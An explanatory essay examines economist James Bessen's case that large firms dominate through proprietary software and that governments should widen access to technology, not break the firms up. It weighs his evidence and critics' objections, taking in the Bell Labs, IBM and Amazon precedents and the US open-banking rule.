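# James Bessen's remedies for the dominance of large firms: opening technology instead of breaking companies up

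## Why Bessen blames limited access to technology and not the size of firms

James Bessen is an economist at Boston University School of Law who studies how new technology spreads and who gains from it. According to his *Curriculum Vitae* (Bessen, 2026), he founded the software company Bestinfo in 1983 and ran it for ten years, during which it developed the first desktop publishing program that showed a page on screen as it would print. In *The New Goliaths* (2022), he examines why the leading firms in most American industries have become much harder to dislodge since about 2000. He thinks they stay on top because rivals cannot get access to their technology. He disagrees with the many critics of large companies who blame weak antitrust enforcement and call for breakups, meaning orders that split a company or make it sell a line of business. He would have governments encourage or compel the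 leading firms to open their technology while leaving the firms whole.

Bessen discloses that Google and the Koch Foundation have paid for some of his research. The economist Luigi Zingales asked him about this on *Does Software Actually Slow Innovation?*, an episode of the podcast Capitalisn't. Bessen called the worry valid, but said that the money came with no strings directly attached, that he did not think it had affected the work significantly, and that one funder no longer talks to him. The funding is relevant because his conclusion that large technology firms should stay in one piece suits Google, although his proposal to make such firms share code and data suits it much less.

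### Software that rivals cannot buy

In an interview, BU Today's *School of Law Expert Jim Bessen’s New Book*, Bessen defines proprietary software as the large systems that a firm builds around its own needs, sometimes for billions of dollars, together with the data, computers and organizational changes that make them work. The firm typically does not sell or license the result. Walmart's inventory management system is proprietary in this sense, but Microsoft Word is not, because any competitor can buy it. Bessen told Zingales that some firms run open-source code but keep their data private, while others use public data and keep their code private.

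Bessen's explanation starts from a weakness of mass production: to keep costs low, factories and chain stores had to standardize, selling millions of people the same few things. In an article drawn from the book, he describes the old chain stores as a way of handling information. Finding out which manufacturers make good products is expensive, and a chain can spread the expense over all its stores. But a head office that picks the goods for every store knows less about what sells in a particular town. An independent shopkeeper knows the town but cannot afford to try out many products.

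Software loosens this trade-off because it is modular. Programmers can write the code for one more product, or one more feature in a car, largely without touching the rest, and this costs much less than altering a physical system. Walmart could let its store managers adjust to local demand while headquarters monitored results and passed on what other stores had learned. As a result, according to *The Intangible Divide* (Bessen and Wang, 2024), a Walmart Supercenter carries 140,000 different items, against 10,000 to 12,000 in a Dollar General store. Large banks similarly used transaction data to fit credit card terms to each borrower. Such firms have the low costs of scale and can still cater to individual tastes, so a newcomer with one excellent product has to compete with their whole range.

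Complexity also makes these systems hard to copy. Bessen contrasts them with earlier technologies such as the automatic transmission, which General Motors introduced in 1940. *Unlocking Frontier Technology* (Bessen, 2021) reports that every major American carmaker offered one by the early 1950s, partly because General Motors licensed its design to rivals including Ford, and partly because other firms developed their own. Economists call this spread of a technology between firms diffusion. Walmart had no comparable reason to license its logistics system to Sears, since fiercer competition might have cut profits at both chains, though shoppers would have gained. Imitation without a license is also slow, because a rival needs the code, the data, the trained people and the organization all together, and workers change jobs less often than they used to.

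Bessen explains the contrast by saying that systems like Walmart's set a firm apart from its rivals, whereas older technologies saved costs. General Motors' transmission does not fit this explanation well, because it was also a selling point. Bessen gave Zingales a better one when he said that General Motors lost some sales to Ford's Lincoln division, but the market grew so much that licensing the transmission was still profitable. This suggests that a firm will open its technology when doing so enlarges the market, and keep it closed when doing so would mostly move customers between sellers.

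### Four trends, and how firmly software explains them

Bessen reports in *How Big Companies Use Technology To Stifle Competition* that firms spent $19 billion on software for their own use in 1985 and now spend more than $240 billion a year, excluding companies whose product is software. Dollar totals over so long a span overstate the increase, but custom software also grew from 2 percent of American nonresidential fixed investment in 1980 to more than 9 percent in 2023, as Jiang and Rubinton (2024) show in *The Adoption of Non-Rival Inputs and Firm Scope*, a working paper of the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis. By Bessen's count, the four largest firms in each industry have raised investment in their own software eightfold since 2000, far more than the firms ranked just below them.

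Bessen's most striking measure is the displacement rate, the chance that one of the top four firms in an industry by sales drops out of the top four within four years. In *Declining Industrial Disruption* (2021), Bessen, Denk and colleagues found that this rate rose for several decades, then fell after 2000 from over 20 percent to around 10 percent. In his October 2023 article *How Software Stifles Competition and Innovation*, Bessen writes that the rate for banks fell from 14.9 percent in the 1990s to 10.1 percent in the 2010s.

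Industry concentration, the top four firms' share of sales, has also risen by 4 to 5 percent in most sectors since the 1980s. Meanwhile, productive firms have grown on average only half as fast since 2000 as equally productive firms did in the 1980s and 1990s. This matters because an economy grows richer partly by having more productive firms take customers from less productive ones. A study of business microdata, whose abstract appears in Marginal Revolution's *Lower responsiveness to change is part of America's productivity problem* (2018), found a similar but milder decline among young high-tech firms. The responsiveness of their hiring to productivity had dropped to about half its 1990s peak in manufacturing, and to about two thirds across the whole economy.

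These changes happened together, but that does not show that software caused them. The best causal evidence is for the link between software and concentration. Bessen's *Industry Concentration and Information Technology* (2020) used instrumental variables, a method that considers only the differences in technology use that stem from an outside factor, one that affects concentration in no other way. He estimates that proprietary systems account for most of the growth in concentration. Brynjolfsson, Jin and Wang's *Information Technology, Firm Size, and Industrial Concentration*, a 2023 working paper, applied the same kind of method to Census data on individual firms and judged the effect likely causal.

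The case is weaker for displacement. Bessen, Denk and colleagues used a production function, an equation that relates a firm's output to its capital and labor, and found that top firms kept their places longer where they had invested heavily in software. They call this an association in the abstract posted by Boston University, but in their summary for general readers they write that the relationship appears to be causal. In 2023, Bessen claimed only a correlation between the leaders' software spending and the slower growth of small productive firms.

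### The argument for opening firms and keeping them whole

Put in order, the reasoning runs like this:

1. Proprietary systems benefit customers.
2. Only large firms can build them.
3. The harm comes from slow diffusion, which leaves everyone else without them.
4. So policy should widen access to the systems and keep the firms that build them intact.

Hardly anyone disputes Bessen's opening premise that technology brings benefits. Shoppers get more choice, borrowers get more credit, and the most technology-intensive firms pay 17 percent more than the least technology-intensive ones for the same non-computing jobs.

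Bessen opposes breakups because he thinks large, complex systems need large firms to invest in them. "The problem is not 'bigness' per se," he wrote in 2021. Bessen and Wang's figures fit this view, with a few hundred firms accounting for more than 90 percent of the recent growth in capital spending on software and research. But the figures only show which firms build such systems now, not which others could. The need for large firms is a reason not to cut a logistics network in half, but it is no argument against making a company sell a separate business that the network does not depend on. Bessen's 2021 wording allows for such a sale, because he rejects breaking companies up "in ways that might eliminate the benefits." A year later he told BU Today more flatly that breaking up large corporations should not be the goal.

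Bessen's argument depends mostly on the slow diffusion of technology, but recent research, including some of his own, complicates it. Software has become much cheaper relative to other investment goods, yet Bessen and Wang found that the share of firms making no capital investment in software or research has grown. They attribute this to rivalry. Firms invest less when others in their industry invest more, because a stronger competitor may soon make the new system worthless. For research spending, they have plausibly causal evidence of this effect. Dollar General could add product lines, but each would probably compete with something Walmart already sells. If this explanation is right, some firms lack the technology because it would not be profitable for them, and opening the leader's system would help them less than Bessen's argument suggests.

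De Ridder (2024), in *Market Power and Innovation in the Intangible Economy*, attributes the same slowdown to the way software changes firms' costs. Software raises a firm's fixed costs and lowers the cost of each additional sale. Firms that use a lot of it therefore have an advantage that deters others from entering, even if no firm keeps its technology to itself.

Jiang and Rubinton's September 2025 version finds a smaller effect than Bessen claims but lends some support to his remedy. In a model fitted to Census data, advances in producing custom software explain about 20 percent of the rise in concentration, whereas Bessen says "most." The two estimates are not strictly comparable, since theirs concerns the top 1 percent of firms and his the top four in each industry. When they ran the model with every firm using custom software, cheaper software reduced concentration, and productivity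 grew about as much as before. So in their model uneven adoption concentrates an industry, which is close to Bessen's argument. However, the model has no channel by which one firm's technology reaches another, so it cannot show whether compulsory sharing would produce the same result.

*Measuring Creative Destruction* (Kakhbod, Kogan and colleagues, May 2026) estimates how exposed a firm is to displacement by comparing the technology described in its annual report with other firms' patents. Exposed firms later lost profits and revenue, but the paper found no significant link between displacement and average productivity in an industry. The paper's measure of displacement is quite different from a top-four ranking, but the finding is a reason to be cautious about assuming that an economy must grow slowly when its leading firms are rarely displaced.

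### Mergers, and the work left for antitrust

The best-known rival explanation, which congressional investigators argued in a 2020 report, is that lax antitrust policy since the 1980s let dominant firms buy up their competition. Bessen doubts this mainly because of the timing. According to Michel's summary of the displacement study, acquisitions by top-four firms peaked in the mid-1990s and then held roughly steady, averaging 0.6 a year, so they cannot easily explain a change that began around 2000. They also had no significant effect in the statistical model. Bessen adds that Walmart and Amazon grew mainly by running their businesses better than others did. He also points out that startups still enter markets and find early funding, with twice as many early-stage financings as in 2006, but run into trouble when they try to grow.

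Counting acquisitions gives the purchase of a minor supplier the same weight as the purchase of the one startup that might have become a serious rival. Bessen's evidence is therefore much better at ruling out a wave of acquisitions as the cause of large firms' dominance than at ruling out a few well-chosen ones. He concedes that large technology firms sometimes buy companies to shut down competition and that stricter merger enforcement might help.

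Bessen gives antitrust a fairly specific role, though he rejects it as a cure for size. He wants authorities to watch dominant firms for abuse. He would consider giving them more money and expertise, because platforms often charge one group of customers below cost and recover the money from another, which makes predatory pricing hard to recognize. He also wants authorities to use their powers to open up technology. They could order a firm to license its code as a remedy for anticompetitive conduct or as a condition of a merger, place key data in the public domain, or require an interface that outsiders can use. He cites Bell Labs and IBM as precedents.

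Most of these remedies legally require a violation or a merger, but in Bessen's account Walmart won its customers by serving them better. Opening up a firm like that would require industry regulation or new legislation, and Bessen proposes both.

### Has concentration risen at all?

In a critical review of *The New Goliaths* for the New York Journal of Books, the reviewer disputes the facts behind Bessen's theory. The reviewer argues that Bessen relies on studies of very broad industries, such as food products, while studies of narrower ones, such as tortilla manufacturing, show virtually no increase in concentration between 2002 and 2017. The Washington think tank ITIF (2021) makes the same case. It found that advanced-technology industries in which the top four firms held less than half of sales outnumbered those in which they held over 80 percent by ten to one.

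This objection is partly right. Bessen's increase in concentration starts in the 1980s, so data that begin in 2002 miss a good part of it. But even his own numbers are modest. The four largest banks' share of the market rose from 14 percent in 1997 to 20 percent, which is far from a monopoly. The reviewer goes too far in suggesting that the whole theory starts to weaken if concentration has not risen. The displacement rate tracks which firms are on top, and it could halve while market shares stayed the same. The objection is still awkward for Bessen because his best causal evidence is for the rise in concentration.

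The reviewer's point about displacement is a stronger objection. In Bessen's own data, the displacement rate in the last decade was about the same as in the 1970s, and Michel reports that turnover among the top 100 firms also fell to lows last seen then. The late 1990s, with which today is compared, were the peak. The large spending on proprietary systems came after the 1970s, so something else can evidently keep leaders in place just as firmly. Bessen also counts the 1970s as part of the period when technology spread fast. Leaders seem able to stay secure even when technology spreads quickly, perhaps because a leader that can license or imitate a newcomer's invention has less to fear from it. Wider access might therefore raise productivity without bringing back the turnover of the 1990s.

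Finally, the reviewer doubts that access is scarce. Any company can buy good systems from Microsoft, Oracle, SAP or hundreds of smaller vendors, and every major retailer knows how Walmart's systems work, but competitors often cannot build the same capabilities and run a business on them. Bessen would not dispute much of this. In 2023 he attributed the difficulty to the combination of software, data and new ways of organizing work, which rivals struggle to imitate even when they can rent some of the parts from a cloud provider. Dollar General, for example, buys packaged software but stocks less than a tenth of what a Walmart Supercenter does.

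Bessen and the reviewer agree more than the review suggests, but their agreement supports Bessen's diagnosis more than his remedy, because a court can order a company to hand over code and data but not the habits of its workforce. The reviewer also asks why any firm would spend heavily on a system that it must then share with competitors. Bessen accepts that mandatory sharing could discourage investment and expects that finding the right balance will take years of experiment, but he cites studies that found past compulsory licensing helped innovation overall.

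## Unbundling, licensing and open standards

Bessen's main remedy is unbundling. A firm unbundles when it takes a technology it had kept for itself or sold only as part of something else and offers it to outsiders as a separate product. Because the firm still owns the technology and can charge for it, Bessen thinks many firms could unbundle profitably. The result is often an open platform, which outsiders may use or build on while its owner keeps control. Other measures also widen access but treat ownership and payment differently.

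| Measure | What happens | Who owns the technology afterwards | Who gets paid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unbundling | The firm sells outsiders access to it | The same firm | The owner, usually at its own price |
| Breakup | An order splits the firm or makes it sell a business | A separate company | The seller, or shareholders who receive stock in the new company |
| Compulsory licensing | An order makes a patent owner let others use its inventions | The patent owner | The owner, at a set fee, or nobody |
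| Interoperability | Firms share interfaces so that their products work together | Each firm keeps its own product | Each firm, by its own customers |
| Open-source release | The firm publishes code that anyone may use and change | Usually the firm, which keeps the copyright | Nobody for the code itself |

Firms that release open-source code usually make their money on something else. IPWatchdog's *‘Software Ownership is Killing Innovation’*, a critical review of Bessen's book, compares such code to a razor, with data storage and consulting as the blades.

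Bessen relies mainly on three cases, in which the companies faced very different amounts of government pressure. Bell Labs' parent company settled an antitrust suit, IBM acted when it had reason to expect one, and Amazon opened its systems by choice.

### Bell Labs shared the transistor before the decree

In the 1950s AT&T ran most of the American telephone network. Together with its research arm, Bell Labs, and its manufacturer, Western Electric, it formed the Bell System. AT&T's local telephone companies bought all their equipment from Western Electric. In January 1949 the Justice Department sued to separate Western Electric from AT&T and split the manufacturer into three competing firms. The Defense Department, which depended on Bell Labs for military research, lobbied for Bell, and the case ended in January 1956 with a consent decree, a settlement that a court can enforce. The decree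 left Bell intact but required it to license its existing patents free of charge to almost any applicant, license later ones for reasonable royalties, and stay out of every business except telecommunications.

The dates do not fit Bessen's 2021 claim that this decree created the semiconductor industry. Bell Labs invented the transistor, the electronic switch on which the industry depends, in 1947. According to PBS, Bell began offering licenses late in 1951, at $25,000 each. Computer History Museum's *1952* describes a nine-day symposium in April of that year for 40 companies that had already paid the fee, while in other accounts, about 30 companies bought licenses afterwards. AT&T's list, reprinted by the electronics magazine EEJournal, dates many of the early licenses to March and April 1952. On any of these accounts, licensing began about four years before the decree.

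The lawsuit still mattered because Bell's managers did not want to draw attention to their market power by charging high prices while the case was open (Nagler, Schnitzer and Watzinger, 2021, *Fostering the Diffusion of General Purpose Technologies*). Jack Morton, a Bell engineer, also argued that the company would learn from other firms' improvements. Bell therefore shared the transistor under legal threat but also partly in its own interest, which makes this a better example of Bessen's idea of nudging firms than the court order he cites.

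Nagler and colleagues measured the effect using patent citations. Inventors must cite the earlier patents they build on, so citations give a rough count of follow-on inventions. They compared 72 of Bell's transistor patents with other companies' patents from the same year and field that had received as many citations before 1952. After licensing began, yearly citations to the transistor patents rose by about 135 percent relative to the comparison group. They did not rise further when the decree cut royalties to zero.

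Bell also taught the technology, which is relevant to the worry that a court can order a firm to hand over code but not know-how. Companies that attended its symposia increased their citations by a much larger proportion than companies that did not, though they may have been more interested to begin with. Most of the total increase came from companies that had not attended. Those companies could still learn from the published proceedings, which engineers called "Ma Bell's Cookbook."

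The decree made more difference to the rest of Bell's patents. It freed 7,820 of them, or 1.3 percent of all American patents then in force. *How Antitrust Enforcement Can Spur Innovation* (Watzinger, Fackler and colleagues, 2017) compares 4,533 Bell patents from before the lawsuit with 70,180 similar patents held by others. Other companies' citations to the Bell patents rose by 17 percent over about five years. Young, small companies and individual inventors accounted for more than two thirds of the increase.

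However, the researchers found no increase in telecommunications equipment, the industry targeted by the lawsuit. Rivals could now make telephones with Bell's patents, but Bell's local companies would connect only telephones made by Western Electric. The researchers concluded that compulsory licensing does not work against a firm that also controls access to customers without a structural remedy such as a breakup. In the version they published in 2020, Watzinger and colleagues again found gains only outside telecommunications.

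Bessen cites this research in support of licensing, but it is also good evidence against treating licensing as a substitute for a breakup. The government broke up the Bell System in 1984, after a second lawsuit with much the same charges. A rule requiring Bell to connect other firms' telephones might have achieved part of what the breakup did, and earlier, but Western Electric would still have faced no competition in selling to the largest buyer.

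### IBM acted before the government sued

In the 1960s IBM gave free software to users of its computers. As the Computer History Museum's *Software Becomes a Product* explains, this undercut independent companies trying to sell programs. In 1969 IBM began to charge separately for many of its programs, while keeping ownership of them. No court ordered the change, and the Justice Department dropped its antitrust case in the early 1980s without obtaining a remedy.

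The Justice Department's suit against IBM cannot itself have prompted the company's decision to unbundle, though the expectation of a suit could have. In a 2013 oral history from the Computer History Museum, the interviewer Burton Grad, who had served on IBM's unbundling task force, points out that IBM announced its plan in December 1968. The Justice Department sued the following month, and IBM gave the details in the middle of 1969.

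The Computer History Museum's *Grad, Burton and Hugh Williams oral history* (1985) supports that reading. In it, two members of the task force recall that IBM first saw unbundling as a legal necessity and only later as a business opportunity. The legal scholar Tim Wu, in *Tech Dominance and the Policeman at the Elbow* (2020), also credits the antitrust case with pushing IBM to unbundle. Truth on the Market's *The Ghosts of Antitrust Past* (2020) argues that IBM would probably have done so anyway, because computer companies bundle and unbundle their products all the time. IBM might plausibly have priced software separately at some point for that reason, but the task force members' recollections are better evidence of why it did so in 1969.

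An independent software industry grew up afterwards. In *Democratizing Data*, an interview in The Record, published by Boston University, Bessen said the whole market grew so much that IBM ended up far better off with a smaller share of it. This case has no comparison group like the ones in the Bell studies, so it is hard to know how much of the growth came from IBM's decision.

### Amazon rented out its computers by choice

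In the early 2000s Amazon built computing systems to handle its website's heavy and uneven traffic. In 2006 it began renting them to the public as Amazon Web Services, which started the cloud computing industry. Its customers, who pay for what they use, range from one-person companies to Target, a rival retailer. Bessen treats this as the model for other firms, because Amazon gave up some of a known advantage and earned a great deal from the new business.

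Amazon opened something narrower than what Bessen means by proprietary software. Nearly every business needs computing capacity, and Target can rent it from Amazon without getting Amazon's customer data or warehouse expertise. Amazon goes further by letting other merchants sell on its website and use its delivery services, but they compete in a store that Amazon controls.

The main evidence that cloud services help small companies comes from *Economies before Scale* (Jin and McElheran, 2018), which used Census Bureau data to follow a large sample of American manufacturing plants from 2006 to 2014. Young plants that could rent information technology as they needed it were more likely to survive, and they grew faster. Jin and McElheran also found that buying traditional computer equipment made young plants more likely to fail. Renting lets a new business avoid a large fixed cost before it knows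 how much it will sell.

A British study by DeStefano, Kneller and Timmis supports the same conclusion. According to ITIF (2019), young firms that adopted cloud services between 2008 and 2015 had 13 percent more annual employment growth than similar firms that lacked the necessary broadband. This comparison is useful because young firms usually have little control over when fast broadband reaches their area.

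Neither study shows that cloud customers later displaced industry leaders. The published version of *Economies Before Scale* (2025) also qualifies the earlier result, arguing that renting gives young businesses access to the latest technology in the short term, while owning it helps them develop their own capabilities over time. This fits Bessen's point that rivals can rent only some parts of a system like Walmart's.

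### When opening pays the owner

A firm's profit in a market is the size of the market times the firm's share times its profit margin. Opening a technology tends to reduce the share and the margin, because rivals become stronger, so the market has to grow enough to make up for both.

In an example with invented figures, a firm has 80 percent of a market with sales of 100 and a margin of 30 percent, so it earns 100 × 0.8 × 0.3 = 24. After it opens its technology, its share falls to 40 percent and its margin to 20 percent. Its profit is now 8 percent of the market's sales, so those sales must grow to 24 ÷ 0.08 = 300 for the firm to earn as much as before.

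License fees make this easier. From 1953, Bell charged a 2 percent royalty for transistors. If the rivals in the example paid that share of their sales, the market would have to reach only about 261.

Transistors could meet a condition like this because they made new products possible. Sony, for instance, was struggling when it licensed the technology, and it went on to sell more than 1.5 million pocket radios. The condition hardly applied to Amazon, because most of its cloud customers did not compete with its store. But Walmart would not meet it, because people will not buy three times as many groceries if Walmart's rivals have better logistics. In a passage quoted by IPWatchdog, Bessen accepts that firms in Walmart's position have too little incentive to license, and those are the firms that worry him most.

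### Should governments encourage firms or force them?

Luigi Zingales thinks Bessen's own reasoning calls for tougher measures. On Capitalisn't, after the interview with Bessen had ended, he said that opening technology pays only if lower prices bring in enough new demand, which will happen in some industries but not in others. Business schools can teach managers to recognize when it pays, but when it doesn't, he wants antitrust authorities to "force the hell out of them."

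Bessen accepts compulsion in some cases, which narrows the disagreement. He told Zingales that opening up is risky and that managers often fail to see how profitable it could be, so a push from government can help. When The Record asked how to win over reluctant firms, he said he did not want the government to micromanage them, and suggested that once one big bank opened up, others might soon follow.

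This is a reasonable answer for firms that would gain from opening their technology but are too cautious to try. It does not work for firms that would lose money by doing so, and Bessen's theory implies that there are many. Zingales is right that encouragement will not be enough for these firms unless the government pays them. Bessen does not specify which firms should have to share or on what terms. He told Zingales that he could confidently recommend only broad directions.

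Zingales's co-host, Bethany McLean, pointed out that compulsory sharing could also fail. Because the crucial ingredient differs between industries, a company with good lobbyists could share one piece of data or software and keep the piece that matters. Zingales replied that this was a reason to use antitrust, which can fit a remedy to each case, rather than uniform regulation. His approach would still miss a firm that won its position fairly, as Bessen says Walmart did.

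Zingales also thinks that Bessen is too kind to platforms. He argues that everyone benefits when Amazon first opens its systems, but that businesses will eventually depend on Amazon for everything and it will raise its charges. He compares ignoring this to jumping from the 50th floor and being pleased with the first 49.

Bessen conceded in 2023 that small firms may become locked in to a cloud provider, but he cited Jin and McElheran's research as evidence that the cloud helps productive startups overall. Their data end in 2014, eight years after Amazon Web Services opened, so they are weak evidence of how a provider will treat customers who can no longer leave. Bessen gives a better answer in his 2021 paper, where he says governments should encourage open platforms even if those platforms then need more antitrust oversight. He also noted on the podcast that Amazon now has some competition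 in cloud services, which gives customers some protection as long as they can switch.

### Would forced sharing discourage investment?

Other critics think Bessen already goes too far. The New York Journal of Books reviewer asks why a firm would build a system that it must share. IPWatchdog's reviewer argues that small inventors need exclusive rights more than large companies do, because they have no famous brand, distribution network or established customers. He would rather make software patents clearer, so that owners can license them more easily.

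Bessen replies that governments can make firms share some code and data without much effect on their incentives. As evidence from past licensing, he cites the Bell study and two papers about German patents that the United States confiscated during the First World War and licensed to American firms from 1919.

Moser and Voena (2012), in *Compulsory Licensing*, examined what happened to American invention by counting the patents that American inventors obtained in each of 7,248 narrow fields of organic chemistry. Of these fields, 336 had received at least one of 727 licensed patents. After the war, Americans patented 20 to 25 percent more in the fields with licenses than they otherwise would have. The full effect took eight or nine years to appear, partly because the patents did not contain everything a chemist needed. The German company BASF, for example, had left critical information out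 of its patent application for making ammonia, and American firms needed almost a decade to replicate the process.

The other paper, *Does Compulsory Licensing Discourage Invention?*, is more relevant to the objection because it looks at Germany, the country that lost control of its patents. Baten, Bianchi and Moser found that licensing in the United States was associated with 28 percent more invention in Germany. Bell also kept investing. Bell Labs grew from 10,000 staff in 1955 to 15,000 in 1965, though it shifted its research toward telecommunications, the only business it could still enter.

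These results are evidence against the claim that compulsory licensing always harms innovation, but they are weaker support for a general duty to share technology. Bell was a monopoly whose regulators let it earn a set return on its capital, so it had little reason to cut research. Watzinger and colleagues write that it would be surprising if its response were typical. More importantly, the owners in all of these studies had already made their inventions before licensing was required. Under a permanent rule, a company would know before it invested that it might have to share the result.

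Watzinger and colleagues use a theoretical model by the economists Acemoglu and Akcigit to explain why this matters. Compulsory licensing helps firms that have fallen behind to catch up, and the closer competition leads all firms to invest more. But licensing also reduces investment by shortening the time a leader can profit from its lead. The Bell decree could only increase investment outside telecommunications, because Bell did not compete in those markets. An order to share Walmart's systems with other retailers would have both effects, and we cannot determine from the historical studies which would be larger.

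The 1956 decree contained a sensible compromise. It required Bell to license its existing patents for free but let it charge for new ones. A similar rule for software could open older systems cheaply while still giving firms a reason to build new ones.

### Holding patent owners to their promises

An open standard is a published technical specification that any firm may use on stated terms. Industry groups write such standards for the internet and telephone networks so that products from different companies work together. A standard often includes patented inventions, which their owners commonly promise to license for fair, reasonable and non-discriminatory fees. Once manufacturers have designed their products around the standard, they cannot easily switch to another, which tempts a patent owner to break the promise and charge more.

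In his 2021 paper, Bessen complains that some firms break their promises to license the patents behind open standards on equal terms, and that recent court decisions have tended to put patent rights ahead of those promises. He wants new rules that keep open standards broadly accessible, which in practice means holding patent owners to their promises. Owners would keep their patents and still earn fees, but they could not shut out a competitor or charge it more than others.

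The worry about investment is much weaker here, because the owner made the promise voluntarily and in return can collect fees from everyone who adopts the standard. Deciding what counts as a reasonable fee is harder. Bell had to charge reasonable royalties for patents issued after the decree, and its rates barely changed, but it could no longer turn an applicant away. Requiring the owner to license every applicant may matter more than the price, since free licenses added little to the spread of the transistor.

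Standards mainly cover the points where systems connect. A good standard might let a small retailer's software exchange orders with any supplier, but the retailer would still have to work out what to stock.

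## Letting customers take their data and employees take their knowledge to rivals

Open standards can connect a small firm's software to other companies' systems, but the firm still lacks the leaders' data and experienced people. Two more of Bessen's remedies would help it get them. Data portability would give customers the right to have a company transfer their records to a rival in usable form. Limits on noncompete agreements, which bar employees from joining or starting a rival for a time after they leave, would make it easier for people to take their knowledge elsewhere.

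Neither remedy requires the company's consent or proof that it broke antitrust law, so both could apply to a firm like Walmart that won its position fairly. But they transfer much less than a whole system. Customers can pass on only their own records, and a departing engineer can use general skills but cannot legally take the source code.

### How open banking works

Open banking applies data portability to bank accounts. Suppose that someone wants to borrow from an online lender that has never dealt with them before:

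1. The customer agrees to let the lender see certain records, such as a year of checking account transactions.
2. The lender sends the customer to their own bank's login page, often through a data aggregator, a company that connects many lenders and apps to many banks.
3. The bank confirms who the customer is and issues a digital permission that covers only those records. The lender never sees the password.
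4. The lender's software requests the records through an application programming interface (API), a standard way for one program to get data from another.
5. The lender examines the customer's income and spending and decides whether to offer a loan, and at what price.

The older alternative is screen scraping. The customer gives the outside company their bank password, and the company logs in as them and copies what it finds. Banks are moving away from this method, but it is still common, according to Consumer Finance Monitor's *Open Banking Regulation in 2026* (2026).

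Bessen argues that customer data gives a handful of large banks a key advantage in credit cards and other markets. If customers could share it, more lenders could use software to predict who will repay, and financial technology startups, or fintechs, could offer services that no single bank can. His examples were Mint and NerdWallet, which showed people all their accounts in one place. (Mint's owner, Intuit, closed it in 2024 and directed its users to another of its services.)

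Under open banking, a new lender gets data from one consenting customer at a time, while a large bank can build its models from the records of millions of borrowers. The new lender can judge an applicant much better than before, but it still has to develop a good method for doing so.

### Europe acted while the American rule stalled

In 2021 Bessen complained that American regulators already had the power to require open banking but had not used it. Section 1033 of the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 gives consumers a right to electronic records about their financial products. The act also created the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which could write rules to make banks comply. By 2021 it had issued none, and Bessen wrote that banks were holding back fintechs by refusing to give customers their own data.

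He contrasted this with the European Union, where the second Payment Services Directive, which took effect in 2018, requires banks to provide interfaces on a non-discriminatory basis. It also forbids banks to require a contract for access, so in practice they cannot charge for the basic service.

The CFPB finally issued its rule in October 2024. It covered credit cards and ordinary deposit accounts, and it required banks to share enough information for an outside company to read transactions and start payments. Banks could not charge for access. Companies that received the data had to accept limits on how they used it.

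Banks sued immediately. The CFPB, under new leadership after the change of administration, first sided with them and asked the court to strike down its own rule. Then some banks announced they would charge substantial fees for data. Banking Dive reports that ten trade associations, representing crypto, retail, fintech and other companies, wrote to President Trump on July 23, 2025, asking him to protect open banking. Six days later the CFPB told the court it would rewrite the rule instead. Morrison Foerster's *On Reconsideration* suggests that lobbying against the fees may partly explain the reversal.

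In October 2025 Judge Danny Reeves, of the federal court in eastern Kentucky, blocked the CFPB from enforcing the 2024 rule while the agency rewrote it. He found that the banks would probably win because the agency had likely exceeded its authority. The first compliance deadline, April 1, 2026, passed without effect. In August 2026 the CFPB sent a new proposal to the White House for review (Consumer Finance Monitor, *CFPB Sends New Section 1033 Open Banking Proposal to OIRA for Review*, 2026). Review normally takes up to 90 days, and the agency must then take public comment before it can issue a final rule.

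Experts interviewed for Berry (2026), *CFPB's open-banking plan likely to ignite new legal battle*, expected more litigation after that, from either the banks or the fintechs, depending on what the proposal does about fees. More than five years after Bessen's complaint, the United States has a data rule, but the CFPB, which wrote it, cannot enforce it.

States may fill some of the gap. Consumer Finance Monitor thinks state officials might argue that they can enforce the 2024 rule themselves, because the injunction binds only the CFPB. A New York bill, still in committee in June 2026, would ban access fees and, unlike the federal rule, cover all consumer financial products and small business accounts. Banks could challenge a state ban on fees by arguing that it conflicts with federal banking law.

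Meanwhile, banks and fintechs are signing private agreements to share data. These keep many services running, but they let the largest banks decide whom to deal with and on what terms, which is the power Bessen wanted the rule to remove.

### Who should pay, and who is responsible for a leak?

Banks say secure interfaces are expensive to run and the companies profiting from them should help pay for them. Fintechs reply that the data belongs to the customer, who should be able to use it for free. A credit union quoted in PYMNTS's *14,000 Open Banking Rule Comments Show Deep Divides Over Privacy* estimated that answering a request costs an institution between $0.05 and $0.25.

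A charge at that level would affect some businesses much more than others. A lender that checks an applicant's account once would hardly notice it. A budgeting app would owe between $18 and $91 a year for each account it updates daily, a lot for a service many people expect to be free. The CFPB reportedly plans to allow fees only after a bank has answered a certain number of requests without charge. Depending on that number, the plan could protect competition in lending while making budgeting apps hard to run.

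A fee that covers a bank's costs would fit Bessen's approach to unbundling. But the bank charges this fee to companies that want to take its customers, so it has a reason to set it well above cost. Regulators would need to cap the fee or at least check it against the bank's costs.

Banks also worry that they will get the blame if a fintech loses customers' data. The risk is real, since each additional company holding someone's records is another target for thieves. But companies share data even without a rule, sometimes through screen scraping, which also exposes the customer's password. EPIC (2025), a privacy organization, urged the CFPB to keep the 2024 rule, partly because its data protections were among the strongest in federal law.

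Small banks have a better complaint about cost. The Congressional Research Service's *Access to Consumer Financial Data* notes that APIs are most common at larger banks and may be relatively more expensive for smaller ones to build and maintain. A rule meant to weaken the leaders could therefore burden their smaller competitors. The 2024 rule sensibly exempted banks with $850 million or less in assets, although this leaves their customers without the right.

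### Has open banking helped new firms?

The best evidence comes from countries that have let bank customers share their data with other firms. Babina, Bahaj and colleagues, in *Customer Data Access and Fintech Entry* (2024), counted 49 countries that had adopted such open banking policies, and found that investment in fintechs rose after adoption. Using detailed British data, they also found that consumers used the new access to get both financial advice and credit, and that small businesses formed new borrowing relationships with fintech lenders.

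These results support Bessen's claim that access to data lets new firms compete, but they do not show that the new firms have displaced any of the largest banks.

The same researchers built a model in which sharing data can also hurt some customers. When customers share data for advice, everyone gains from better products and more competition. When they share it to get credit, lenders can tell more easily who is likely to repay, and people who look risky pay more. People who simply value their privacy also pay more, because a lender may reasonably suspect that an applicant who refuses to share has something to hide. In the model, these higher prices offset part of the benefit from competition. A legal right to share data can therefore pressure people to share it, and asking for their consent does little to relieve that pressure.

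### How employers stop knowledge from leaving

Records are easier to move than know-how, which people mostly take with them when they change jobs. Bessen points to Fairchild Semiconductor, whose former engineers founded dozens of chip companies from the 1960s onward. He thinks it has become harder for employees to leave in this way, and that this is one reason technology now spreads slowly.

Noncompetes are one obstacle to employees taking their knowledge to rivals. In 2014, 35 percent of surveyed workers in computer and mathematical occupations had signed one. How much a noncompete restricts workers varies by state, because courts differ on how long and how broad a ban they will accept and what the employer must give in return.

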